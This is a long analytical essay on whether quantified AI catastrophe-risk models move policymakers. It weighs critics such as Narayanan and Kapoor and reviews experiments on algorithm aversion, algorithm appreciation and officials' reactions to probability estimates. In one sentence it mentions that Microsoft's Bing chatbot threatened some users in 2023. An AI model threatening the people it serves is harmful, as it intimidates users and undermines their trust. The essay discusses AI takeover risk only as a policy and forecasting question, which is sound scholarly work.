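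Track records can't show which forecasters to believe. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, but risks that small seldom come up, and an error of less than one percentage point barely affects a score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it.

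Narayanan and Kapoor give little support to the idea that leaders discount risk models. They think people have "a strong cognitive bias" towards seeing a risk as better founded when it has a number attached. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying risk, give much the same warning about "quantitative bias". If they are all correct, officials will respond to numbers, sometimes mistakenly.

The number may also mean something different to the official who receives it. AI insiders use "p(doom)" as shorthand for their best guess at the probability of disaster. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave hers as 15% and considered this optimistic, which bewildered the experts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean human extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.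 Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe the future they think most likely but "have not tried to quantify probabilities".

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't cover every warning. They say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so the head of an AI company can't cite their argument as a reason to ignore an estimate. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check. Their objection about past cases is weaker for cybercrime, which has incident records. They want every forecast to come with a clear account of its method and evidence, which a structured risk model provides. But such a model falls short of their standard when its most important inputs are guesses,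 as they usually are for the most extreme harms.

A reader objected in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably make things worse. One of their footnotes suggests an answer, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a danger on the public would place the burden on the companies, and no forecast could settle that disagreement.

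### Hidden values and easy targets

Other critics have doubts about models in policy generally. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues argued in a 2020 manifesto in *Nature* that modelling techniques are never neutral, and that a precise number can lead people to overlook other explanations. Koessler and colleagues' guidance on setting thresholds shows how many choices a modeller has to make. A threshold that covers only harm within twelve months leaves out a biological weapons programme that takes several years, and one that covers only direct harm leaves out workers who lose their jobs to AI.

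Koessler and colleagues also cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. This gap presumably reflects different ideas of how much safety is worth. A leader who is told only that a risk is "below the limit" learns nothing about those ideas. Koessler and colleagues accept that it is difficult to decide how much safety is worth, but answer that companies already do so implicitly every time they release a system.

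Scholars writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University object that current rules mostly leave AI companies to assess their own risks, using technical tests that suit their own staff. They think this damages public trust in the results, whatever their merit. They also warn that analysts who start from a single component can misdirect the response. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although run-down public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. By the same logic, officials could heed a risk model that starts from an AI system's abilities and still spend money on the wrong things.

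Breaking a risk estimate into parts also has a political drawback, because it helps hostile critics find numbers to attack as well as helping honest critics find mistakes. In the invented ransomware example, small cuts to four probabilities reduced the expected loss by more than half, and a lobbyist could argue for each cut without lying. If an adviser simply judges that the danger is serious, the lobbyist can attack only the adviser.

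In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that high standards of evidence favour delay, which benefits industry. They are replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, and to politicians who opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 because it addressed harms that nobody had yet observed. They present three quotations that caution against acting on uncertain evidence and ask readers to guess the source of each. The sources are a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress who opposed the California bill, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

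Their deeper complaint is that the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them work for, or take money from, companies that regulation would affect. Officials who insist on strong evidence are therefore waiting for something that the people with most of the data have little reason to produce.

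The comparison with tobacco is not entirely fair. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who called for more evidence were dismissing a good deal of existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control. The warnings about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change were also right, and Casper and colleagues don't count the times when a demand for more evidence prevented a serious mistake.

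Their proposals are more modest than the comparison implies. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI, which are like a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how developers work, which are like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt less burdensome measures, such as registering advanced systems, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because these produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Much of the remaining disagreement is about restricting AI development before strong evidence arrives, which is close to what Christiano asked for.

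### What a leader stands to lose

Much of this debate is irrelevant if leaders already have adequate warnings and fail to act on them. Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who read the analysis made the crucial mistakes most often, analysts sometimes did, and the people who collected the information seldom did. Leaders interpret reports in light of policies they have already adopted, and they are too busy to reconsider much. Because the evidence is usually ambiguous, there is nearly always a reasonable reading that lets the existing policy continue.

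Betts therefore expected little from reforms to intelligence agencies, since each remedy brought problems of its own. More sensitive warning systems, for example, produce more false alarms, which make people less responsive. He thought some failures were inevitable and that governments should be ready to live through them.

Applied to AI, the argument is that leaders respond to what they would lose by acting, how much they trust the messenger, and what they have already promised investors, voters or allies. A risk model changes these very little. It also rests on judgments that leaders can reject, so those who want to carry on will find a way to do so whatever form the warning takes.

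The behavior of AI companies offers some support for this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct. It also reports that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who decides. Tegmark leads the institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the seven outside reviewers worked largely from public material, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. The findings also fit more than one explanation. Koessler and colleagues could say they would expect companies without numerical limits to behave this way.

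Incentives can also shape a risk model. Koessler and colleagues point out that measuring the risk a new system adds requires choosing a baseline, and that it is unclear whether the baseline should include rivals' systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1%, and that it rises to 3% once any company releases a system with a certain ability. Two companies are ready to release one. If each assumes that the other is about to go first, each calculates that its own release adds no risk, and both go ahead. The yearly chance of an attack has then risen by two percentage points, but neither company's estimate includes that increase.

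Incentives may even determine whether a formal risk model exists. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent's lawyers could use the documents in court. A formal risk model puts dangers in writing, which makes it easier to hold a company accountable for inaction and so gives the company a reason not to commission one. Casper and colleagues want laws that require such documents, so that companies gain nothing by staying ignorant.

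An invented example shows why the drawbacks of acting could matter more than the form of the warning. Suppose a warning reaches the right leader 90% of the time, and a leader who receives it believes it 60% of the time. Half of those who believe it judge it worth acting on, and 40% of those act. Leaders then act on 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 11%, of warnings. If a better form of warning raises belief from 60% to 80% and changes nothing else, they act on about 14%. Even if every leader who received a warning believed it, leaders would act on only 18% of warnings.

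| Invented case | Receives | Believes | Judges worth acting on | Acts | Warnings that lead to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11% |
| More leaders believe it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 14% |
| All believe it | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |
| The model also helps at later steps | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 23% |
| A pre-agreed trigger, with no more belief | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 30% |

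Advocates of structure would object to the assumption that a model affects only belief. A breakdown may show that a cheap safeguard would remove most of the danger, and a published estimate may make inaction embarrassing. The fourth row allows for this, and the share of warnings that lead to action more than doubles from the starting figure. In the last row, leaders believe warnings no more than they did at the start, but they have already weighed the costs and committed to a response. Other numbers would put the rows in a different order. The example also counts every action as a success, although some warnings don't warrant action.

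One weakness of Betts's argument is that he drew on famous failures, and a warning that leaders heed in time often leaves no famous event behind. If well-argued warnings tend to succeed, a study of disasters would miss most of them.

People do not always keep to one view. Tegmark, who advocates the Compton constant, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published on openparliament.ca that he expected American AI legislation to come from a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" of left and right. He thought that rules to protect children would set a precedent for treating AI like any other industry, and that rules on weapons and loss of control could follow. That plan relies on votes and precedent, the kind of thing Betts would have told him to look at.

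### Where evidence can decide

No experiment can settle how much risk is too much, or who should bear the burden of proof. But the disagreement also includes factual claims that people have tested, at least in other fields.

Tegmark's hope that a calculated figure would create political will depends partly on whether leaders give a model's estimate more weight than a person's. Laboratory experiments on how people weigh the two mostly use ordinary volunteers and low-stakes questions.

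Whether officials respond to rigour is a separate question. An official might be impressed by a number without caring how it was produced, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If officials judge a claim the same way whether the evidence for it is strong or weak, a carefully built model will be no more persuasive than a sloppy one, and companies will have little reason to pay for careful modelling.

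Past cases can help show whether warnings failed because they lacked rigour. If Betts is right, leaders should have ignored precise, well-supported warnings about as readily as vague ones when acting was expensive. If structure matters, leaders should have acted more often on formal analyses of reactors, spacecraft and epidemics than on professional opinion about the same dangers. This comparison could mislead, because engineers tend to do formal analysis in industries where a regulator already has the power and duty to act.

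The last claim is that agreeing on a trigger in advance matters more than the form the trigger takes. The trigger can be a modelled probability, a test score, a count of cases or a panel's vote. If governments and companies act as reliably on the simple triggers as on the modelled ones, the prior commitment mostly explains why they act, and the model is optional. If they rewrite their triggers whenever acting would require a large sacrifice, neither the model nor the commitment is enough to make them act.

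## Experiments on trust in models and in human advisers

Psychologists have often tested whether people give a calculation more weight than an opinion, as Tegmark's hope for the Compton constant assumes.

### Measuring how far advice moves someone

In a typical experiment, a participant makes a first estimate, receives an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one, often with a small cash prize for accuracy. Weight of advice is the distance the participant moves towards the adviser's estimate, divided by the gap between that estimate and the participant's first one. It is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. If a minister thinks that a harm has a 10% chance, an adviser says 40%, and the minister settles on 19%, the minister has moved 9 points across a gap of 30, which is a weight of 0.3.

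Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people in earlier experiments moved their estimates 30–35% of the way toward the advice they received, on average. This is usually too little, because someone who hears the estimate of one randomly chosen peer will generally be most accurate by averaging it with their own. People move less than that because they overrate their own first guess.

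The average weight people give to advice can hide very different reactions. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises three studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time. If half of a group doesn't move at all and the group's average weight is 0.3, the other half must have moved 60% of the way towards the advice. A warning that moves half its audience this far could change some decisions that a smaller shift by everyone would not.

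Weight of advice measures a change in belief, which is only part of heeding a warning. Under the cost-loss rule, a minister whose estimate has risen from 10% to 19% should now act if the threshold for acting is 15%, but should still wait if it is 25%. To reach the 25% threshold, the minister would have to give the advice a weight of at least 0.5.

### Losing faith in a model that errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In three of them, participants acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read the test scores, interview ratings and other details of real former applicants and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data.

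The researchers varied the experience people had before making the paid forecasts. In the first study, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the true result.

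The model forecast much better than the participants. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, against 0.16 for the participants' predictions, and betting on it would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence in the model averaged 2.49, against 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. People who saw their own mistakes lost less confidence in themselves, and that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

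Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to give less weight to a computed estimate than to a human one of equal or lower quality. They also found it when participants had to choose between the model and another person, and when the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that could test it, these people were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it work, and the difference was statistically significant.

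The effect was modest. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Some loss of confidence was also reasonable. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and people to get about 17, but the model got 6 and people got 2. Those who responded to the model's errors by betting on human forecasts were still mistaken, because those forecasts were even less accurate.

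### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the adviser make any mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The researchers told some of them that this was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.30 among those told it came from people and 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm.

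An adviser who presents an AI risk estimate can often choose whether to attribute it to an algorithm or to people. Logg and colleagues found that people give an estimate more weight when they think an algorithm produced it, an effect they called algorithm appreciation. They found it again when people predicted the chart positions of pop songs and guessed how attractive and funny one stranger would find another. The last two columns of the table apply the weights to the minister who starts at 10% and hears 40%.

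| Task | Weight if from people | Weight if from an algorithm | Minister's final estimate, people | Minister's final estimate, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, online participants | 0.30 | 0.45 | 19.0% | 23.5% |
| Song rankings | 0.21 | 0.37 | 16.3% | 21.1% |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| A man's weight, mostly students | 0.35 | 0.50 | 20.5% | 25.0% |

In this example, the label "algorithm" makes a difference of about 3.5 to 5 percentage points. It would change a minister's decision only if the minister's threshold for acting lay in that narrow band.

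Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions of the result. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice more weight, by 0.14, but people had given the algorithm more weight, by about 0.11. The belief that people distrust computed advice was apparently more widespread than the evidence justified.

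People's trust in an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked participants whose estimate should determine their pay, without showing them how well anyone had done before. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The chief executive of an AI company probably already has an opinion about the danger of AI, so the second comparison is closer to their situation.

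For the last experiment, a US government employee who worked in national security helped recruit 70 professionals from the field through its mailing lists. Most were US government employees or contractors. They and 301 members of the public guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts about 2016 and 2017: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The advice on the forecasts was the average view of competitors in a forecasting tournament, and the researchers attributed it either to the forecasters or to an algorithm.

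Members of the public again gave the algorithm more weight. The professionals heavily discounted the advice whichever label it had, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate with advice from people, but the public was more accurate than the professionals with advice from the algorithm.

For AI warnings, this may be the most important result in the paper, but it rests on only three forecasts. In one, the advice gave sanctions a 12% chance and they were imposed on 29 December 2016, so anyone who had started above 12% did better by ignoring it. The professionals were also older than the public sample, and 67 of the 70 were men, so job experience might not explain the whole difference. The experiment still shows that a label that influences the public may have little effect on people who forecast for a living.

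### Why the results differ

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies, before seeing any results, either preferred the model to human forecasts or had no clear preference. Both sets of experiments are consistent with people trusting a calculation until they see it make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues did not claim to have shown a general dislike of algorithms, though many later writers have cited them as if they had.

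Other results complicate this explanation. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noted that the pattern had reversed in studies where people extend a series of past values, such as monthly sales. Those studies had measured how far people moved towards advice, while studies of forecasting from case details had asked people to choose a forecaster. When Harvey and De Baets asked people to choose a forecaster for a series of past values, the difference between the two kinds of task disappeared, so part of the disagreement came from how researchers measured preference. They also found that showing people how accurate the algorithm and the human judges were could remove the effect of feedback.

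Xin Qin of Sun Yat-sen University and colleagues pooled 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations on average, and when either failed, they favoured humans by 0.50. If responses follow a bell curve, about 61% of one group scores above the other group's average when the difference is 0.27, and about 69% does when it is 0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for diagnosing skin cancer because they think a doctor will understand their particular case.

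A forecast of an AI disaster doesn't seem to need to be personalized, although a chief executive might believe that a general model misses what is special about the company's own safeguards. The condition about capability is harder to meet, because a leader who doubts that anyone can forecast an unprecedented event is unlikely to think that a model does it better than a respected scientist. By this account, a risk model would then be at a disadvantage.

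*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, participants had a modest preference against AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. This preference shrank to almost nothing in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. It was stronger in areas such as public safety than in business. A warning about AI concerns public safety, but the person receiving it may run a business, so it is unclear which result applies.

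The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that consumers reacted worst to robots. Both reviews combine very different things, including restaurant robots, medical tools and financial advisers. Neither gives a single number for how people treat computed advice, and an average across such cases would not predict what a minister does with a risk estimate.

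### Liking an adviser and using the advice

Qin and colleagues also found that people's preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. An official who says in a survey that formal models are more credible is reporting an attitude, and may be less likely to heed a model's warning than that answer suggests.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, compared the advice people say they prefer with the advice they follow. Participants forecast geopolitical events, received advice, and could then change their forecasts. Asked which kind of advice they preferred, they chose humans for politics and algorithms for economics. In the second of the two studies, they could also choose a combination of human and algorithmic advice, and they preferred it for both subjects. None of these preferences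 affected how much they changed their forecasts after receiving advice. They paid attention mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with themselves.

Those participants received advice whether or not they had asked for it, which might explain why their preferences didn't matter. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (*Decision*, 2025) reports two follow-up experiments in which people had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice. They mostly chose the combination of human and algorithm when it was available. Those who chose it revised their forecasts no differently from people who chose another source, and having the combination available did not make participants more accurate.

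The workshop paper on AI risk modelling suggested a combination of this kind, with people overseeing simulated experts. This may well make the estimates better and more welcome, but on this evidence it would not make officials heed them any more.

In the follow-up, people who had to pay for advice asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask. This may be because they bought advice on the questions where they knew least. Even so, the result gives some reason to think that a leader who commissions a risk model will use it better than one who is given it without asking, whereas most public warnings about AI are unsolicited.

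Giving people some control over the estimate can also change their behaviour. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use a model they know to be imperfect if they can modify it, even slightly. An AI risk model could allow this more easily than an opinion could. A minister who thinks the experts have overestimated an attacker's chance of breaking in can lower that figure and see how much the total risk falls. The minister might then trust the result more, though a minister who wanted a low total could also change the figures to get one.

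### Civil servants and cadets

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) came closer to the people who receive official warnings, with three experiments in the Netherlands. The experiments tested whether public decision makers show automation bias, a tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and evidence that contradicted it.

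Neither of the first two studies, with 605 and 904 Dutch citizens, showed that people were more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A third study, the largest test on officials among these experiments, gave the same result with 1,345 civil servants. It gives no evidence that officials would set aside their doubts about a warning because it was computed, or that they would be especially reluctant to accept such a warning.

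Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different bias in the second study. Citizens were more likely to follow advice about a person when it agreed with stereotypes of that person's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Shortly before the study, the Dutch public had learned through the childcare benefits scandal that the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

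The citizens' behaviour gives reason to doubt that a model can overcome a leader's existing beliefs. If people accept advice because it matches what they already think, an executive who considers AI safe will welcome a low risk estimate and question a high one, whoever produced it. This is only a plausible guess, because beliefs about AI safety differ from ethnic stereotypes. The contrast with the civil servants suggests that a recent scandal can weaken this bias, at least for the kind of error the scandal exposed.

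Soldiers may have more practice with machine advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. In May 2025, they ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

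Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run earlier on 9,000 adults in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgment than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what it deserved. The researchers think training in warfare and in the use of AI is a likely reason, but say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited took part, and the volunteers might have been more interested in the subject. Identifying a target is also a poor stand-in for weighing a disaster that might happen next year. Still, the comparison shows that responses to machine advice differ between groups, and that familiarity with these systems can be compatible with using them sensibly.

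### Advisers who might have an agenda

People who warn about AI often face doubts about their motives. Researchers whose income depends on AI safety have a reason to find danger, while employees of AI companies have a reason not to. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) studied this problem with 262 students at Waseda University in Tokyo in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*.

A computer picked a virtual pot, either a blue one with three blue balls and two red, or a red one with three red and two blue. In each round, an adviser saw three balls drawn from it and sent a hint, "blue" or "red", to a guesser, who then guessed the pot's colour. The pot stayed the same for ten or twenty rounds, and nobody learned whether the guesses were right until the end. Some advisers earned money when the guesser was right, some whenever the guesser said "blue", and some whenever the guesser said "red".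 The guesser knew how common each type was but not which one was sending the hints.

In most versions, the guesser saw no balls and had nothing better to go on than the hint. A perfectly rational guesser would then always follow it, because there was some chance that the adviser was honest. But when a human adviser might be biased, guessers followed the hint only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow it when the adviser had just changed it or kept repeating it. Kamijo and colleagues interpret this as a dilemma for experts, who look ignorant if they change their advice and biased if they never do. When guessers knew that the adviser was honest, repeating the hint no longer made them less likely to follow it, but changing it still did.

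People who warn about AI for years face the same problem. If their risk estimate stays at 10%, listeners may think it is a matter of faith, and if it rises and falls with each new system, they may think it is a guess. A structured model might help, because its builders can point to the input that changed. The experiment didn't test this, because its advisers could only send a colour.

Guessers followed hints from computer advisers 6.1 percentage points more often than hints from human advisers, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The difference was 15.2 points among the 44 guessers whose adviser was biased. Kamijo and colleagues think people trust the computer because they do not suspect it of hidden motives.

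That explanation is not fully convincing, because the guessers knew that some of the computers were programmed to push one colour. They also had another reason to distrust the humans. Guessers penalised advisers for changing their hints, and honest humans did this more often than honest computers, mostly because they reacted to the latest three balls and neglected the earlier ones. The games with computer advisers were also twice as long as most of those with human advisers.

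The larger gap is worrying if it is real, because people followed a biased adviser's hints more often when a computer sent them. Such hints contain almost no information about the pot, so a guesser who follows them serves someone else's interest. Guessers couldn't have known this at the time, but the result would encourage anyone who wanted to pass off an opinion as a neutral calculation.

### From the laboratory to AI warnings

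Nobody has seen a model of AI catastrophe succeed or fail, because no such catastrophe has happened. People in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had also seen no results, and they gave the algorithm slightly more weight. Leaders may still judge a risk model by other forecasts that they have seen go wrong, including forecasts about AI. They may also count a year without a catastrophe against a model that gave one a 10% chance, as people who expect 30 perfect answers out of 50 probably would.

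Participants in these experiments learned little about who had made the algorithms. Logg and colleagues often told them only that "an algorithm" had produced the estimate, and Dietvorst and colleagues described their model as the work of "thoughtful analysts". An AI risk model has named authors, whose opinions about AI are often public, and critics have every reason to mention those opinions. A minister might then hear that people who worry about AI have built a model that predicts danger from AI. None of these studies compared trust in a model described that way with trust in an expert's opinion.

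Many of the studies behind the two large reviews tested whether people accept advice or service from an AI system. An AI risk model may instead be a set of specialists' estimates combined in an ordinary simulation, and a minister who dislikes advice from chatbots might have no objection to such a model. The findings would be more relevant to risk models that use a language model to simulate experts.

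The stakes differ even more. Logg and colleagues rewarded accuracy with entries into a draw for $10 or, for the professionals, an iPad. Participants had no other reason to prefer a particular answer and lost nothing by changing their minds. If the head of an AI company accepts a high estimate, the company may have to delay a product while its rivals carry on. An experiment can measure how much the label affects the beliefs of people who only want to be right, but not how much of that effect would remain if they strongly wanted to believe something else.

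Even if the effect carried over in full, it would often be too small to change a decision. Suppose a sceptical executive puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at 0.1% and hears Christiano's estimate of 10%. Using the weights from the photograph experiment, the executive's estimate would rise to about 3.1% if the figure came from people and about 4.6% if it came from an algorithm. The executive would act in neither case if the threshold for acting were 5%, and in both if it were 2%. Whether a sceptic acts usually depends more on their initial estimate and the cost of acting than on whether the figure came from people or an algorithm. Professionals like those Logg and colleagues studied would change their estimates less.

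None of these experiments showed participants a breakdown of the estimate, the feature of risk models that advocates value most. Participants saw a number or a colour, with at most a sentence about how it was produced. Dietvorst and colleagues thought that openness could make people more comfortable with a model because they understood it, or could make it easier for them to notice that it was going to be wrong. Both seem likely with AI risk models, whose weakest inputs are easy to find.

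A direct test would not be very expensive. Researchers could give three groups of officials the same 10% estimate, presented as an expert's opinion, a model's result, or a model's result with its breakdown, and ask them to recommend how to spend a real budget. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the photograph experiment, they would need about 90 officials in each group, or 270 in total. That is about a fifth of the number of civil servants who took part in the Dutch study.

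## How officials respond to numbers, studies and experts

Nobody has run that test with officials and a real budget. Researchers have tried parts of it on working officials, but mostly with hypothetical decisions about matters such as rescuing hostages or getting more children into school.

### Percentages instead of words

American intelligence agencies mostly ask analysts to describe probability in words, and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express it in percentages. A common argument against percentages is that they make guesses look scientific, so leaders may take risks on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this argument on 407 national security officials studying at two American military colleges, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel.

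At the first college, 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some read the chances in words, such as "likely", and others read them as equivalent percentages, such as "65 percent". At the second college, 199 officials read a single version of the hostage story. Everyone rated their support for the action and for waiting for more information on a scale from 1 to 7.

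Percentages made officials at the second college more cautious. Average support for the rescue was 5.33 among those who read words and 4.52 among those who read percentages, while support for waiting was 3.14 and 4.11 respectively. An online sample of 1,458 members of the public was also more cautious when given percentages. The result at the first college was weaker. Across all the stories, percentages lowered support by only 0.10, which could easily be chance, and the one clear drop (0.92) came from the same version of the hostage story that the second college read. The evidence that percentages make officials less willing to act therefore rests on one story, although two groups of officials reacted to it in much the same way.

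In that story, analysts think there is a 65% chance that the hostages are in a certain compound and, if they are, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. If the raid fails, there is a 95% chance that the captors will kill them. A reader who has the percentages can work out that the rescue has only a 52% chance of success (0.65 × 0.8) and a 46% chance of ending with the hostages' deaths. A reader who is told that the first step is "likely" to go well and the second "very likely" may think that the raid will probably work.

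This is one possible reason for the caution, but Friedman and colleagues didn't test it, and they point out that officials may instead dislike basing decisions on numerical judgments. If the first explanation is right, numbers help people reason about a chain of events, as advocates of risk models hope. If officials dislike numbers, they would probably be less receptive to a risk model from the start. Among the public, percentages lowered support by 0.75 in the middling versions of the stories and by only 0.16 in the optimistic ones. That fits the first explanation a little better, since people who merely disliked numbers should have reacted to them in every version.

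Both groups in this experiment saw the breakdown, one in words and one in numbers, and neither saw a combined total. The experiment therefore shows the effect of putting a breakdown into numbers, but it can't show whether a breakdown is better than an overall verdict.

### When the remedy is also a gamble

Acting was the risky choice in the stories. People who warn about AI usually say that carrying on is the risky choice, and they ask for action that requires sacrifices to prevent the harm. Whether numbers help such a warning depends on which choice the leader sees as risky.

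Suppose a company's board is about to approve the release of a new system and learns that there is a 10% chance of serious misuse. Releasing the system is the proposed action, so if the board reacts as the officers did, the number should make it more hesitant. Now suppose a government is considering an order to pause development. Its advisers put the danger at 10% and the chance that a pause would prevent it at 30%. The pause is now the proposed action, and the numbers show that it has only a 3% chance of averting a disaster. The same caution would make ministers less willing to order it and keener to ask for another study. (They might be right, depending on what the pause costs and how bad the disaster would be.)

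Waiting for more information also carries a risk. Take the earlier example of a precaution that costs 10 and avoids a loss of 200, and suppose the harm has a 10% chance of happening within a year, spread evenly over the months. Waiting three months for a study means accepting a 2.5% chance of the loss, or an average loss of 5. If the study then settles whether the harm is coming, the leader takes the precaution only when it is needed, and the total averages about 6, compared with 10 for acting now. If the study settles nothing and the leader takes the precaution anyway, the total averages about 15. Waiting is better only if the study has at least a slightly better than even chance of settling the matter, which few studies of AI risk could offer.

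### Officials who are too sure

The same officials at the first college also had to estimate probabilities. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven terms that ran from "remote" to "almost certain". Those who used percentages had an average error score 14% higher. Their answers were also more extreme, on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. Most of the gap in error scores came from the weakest forecasters. Among officials who were more accurate than the median, Friedman and colleagues found no significant difference between numbers and words.

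Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

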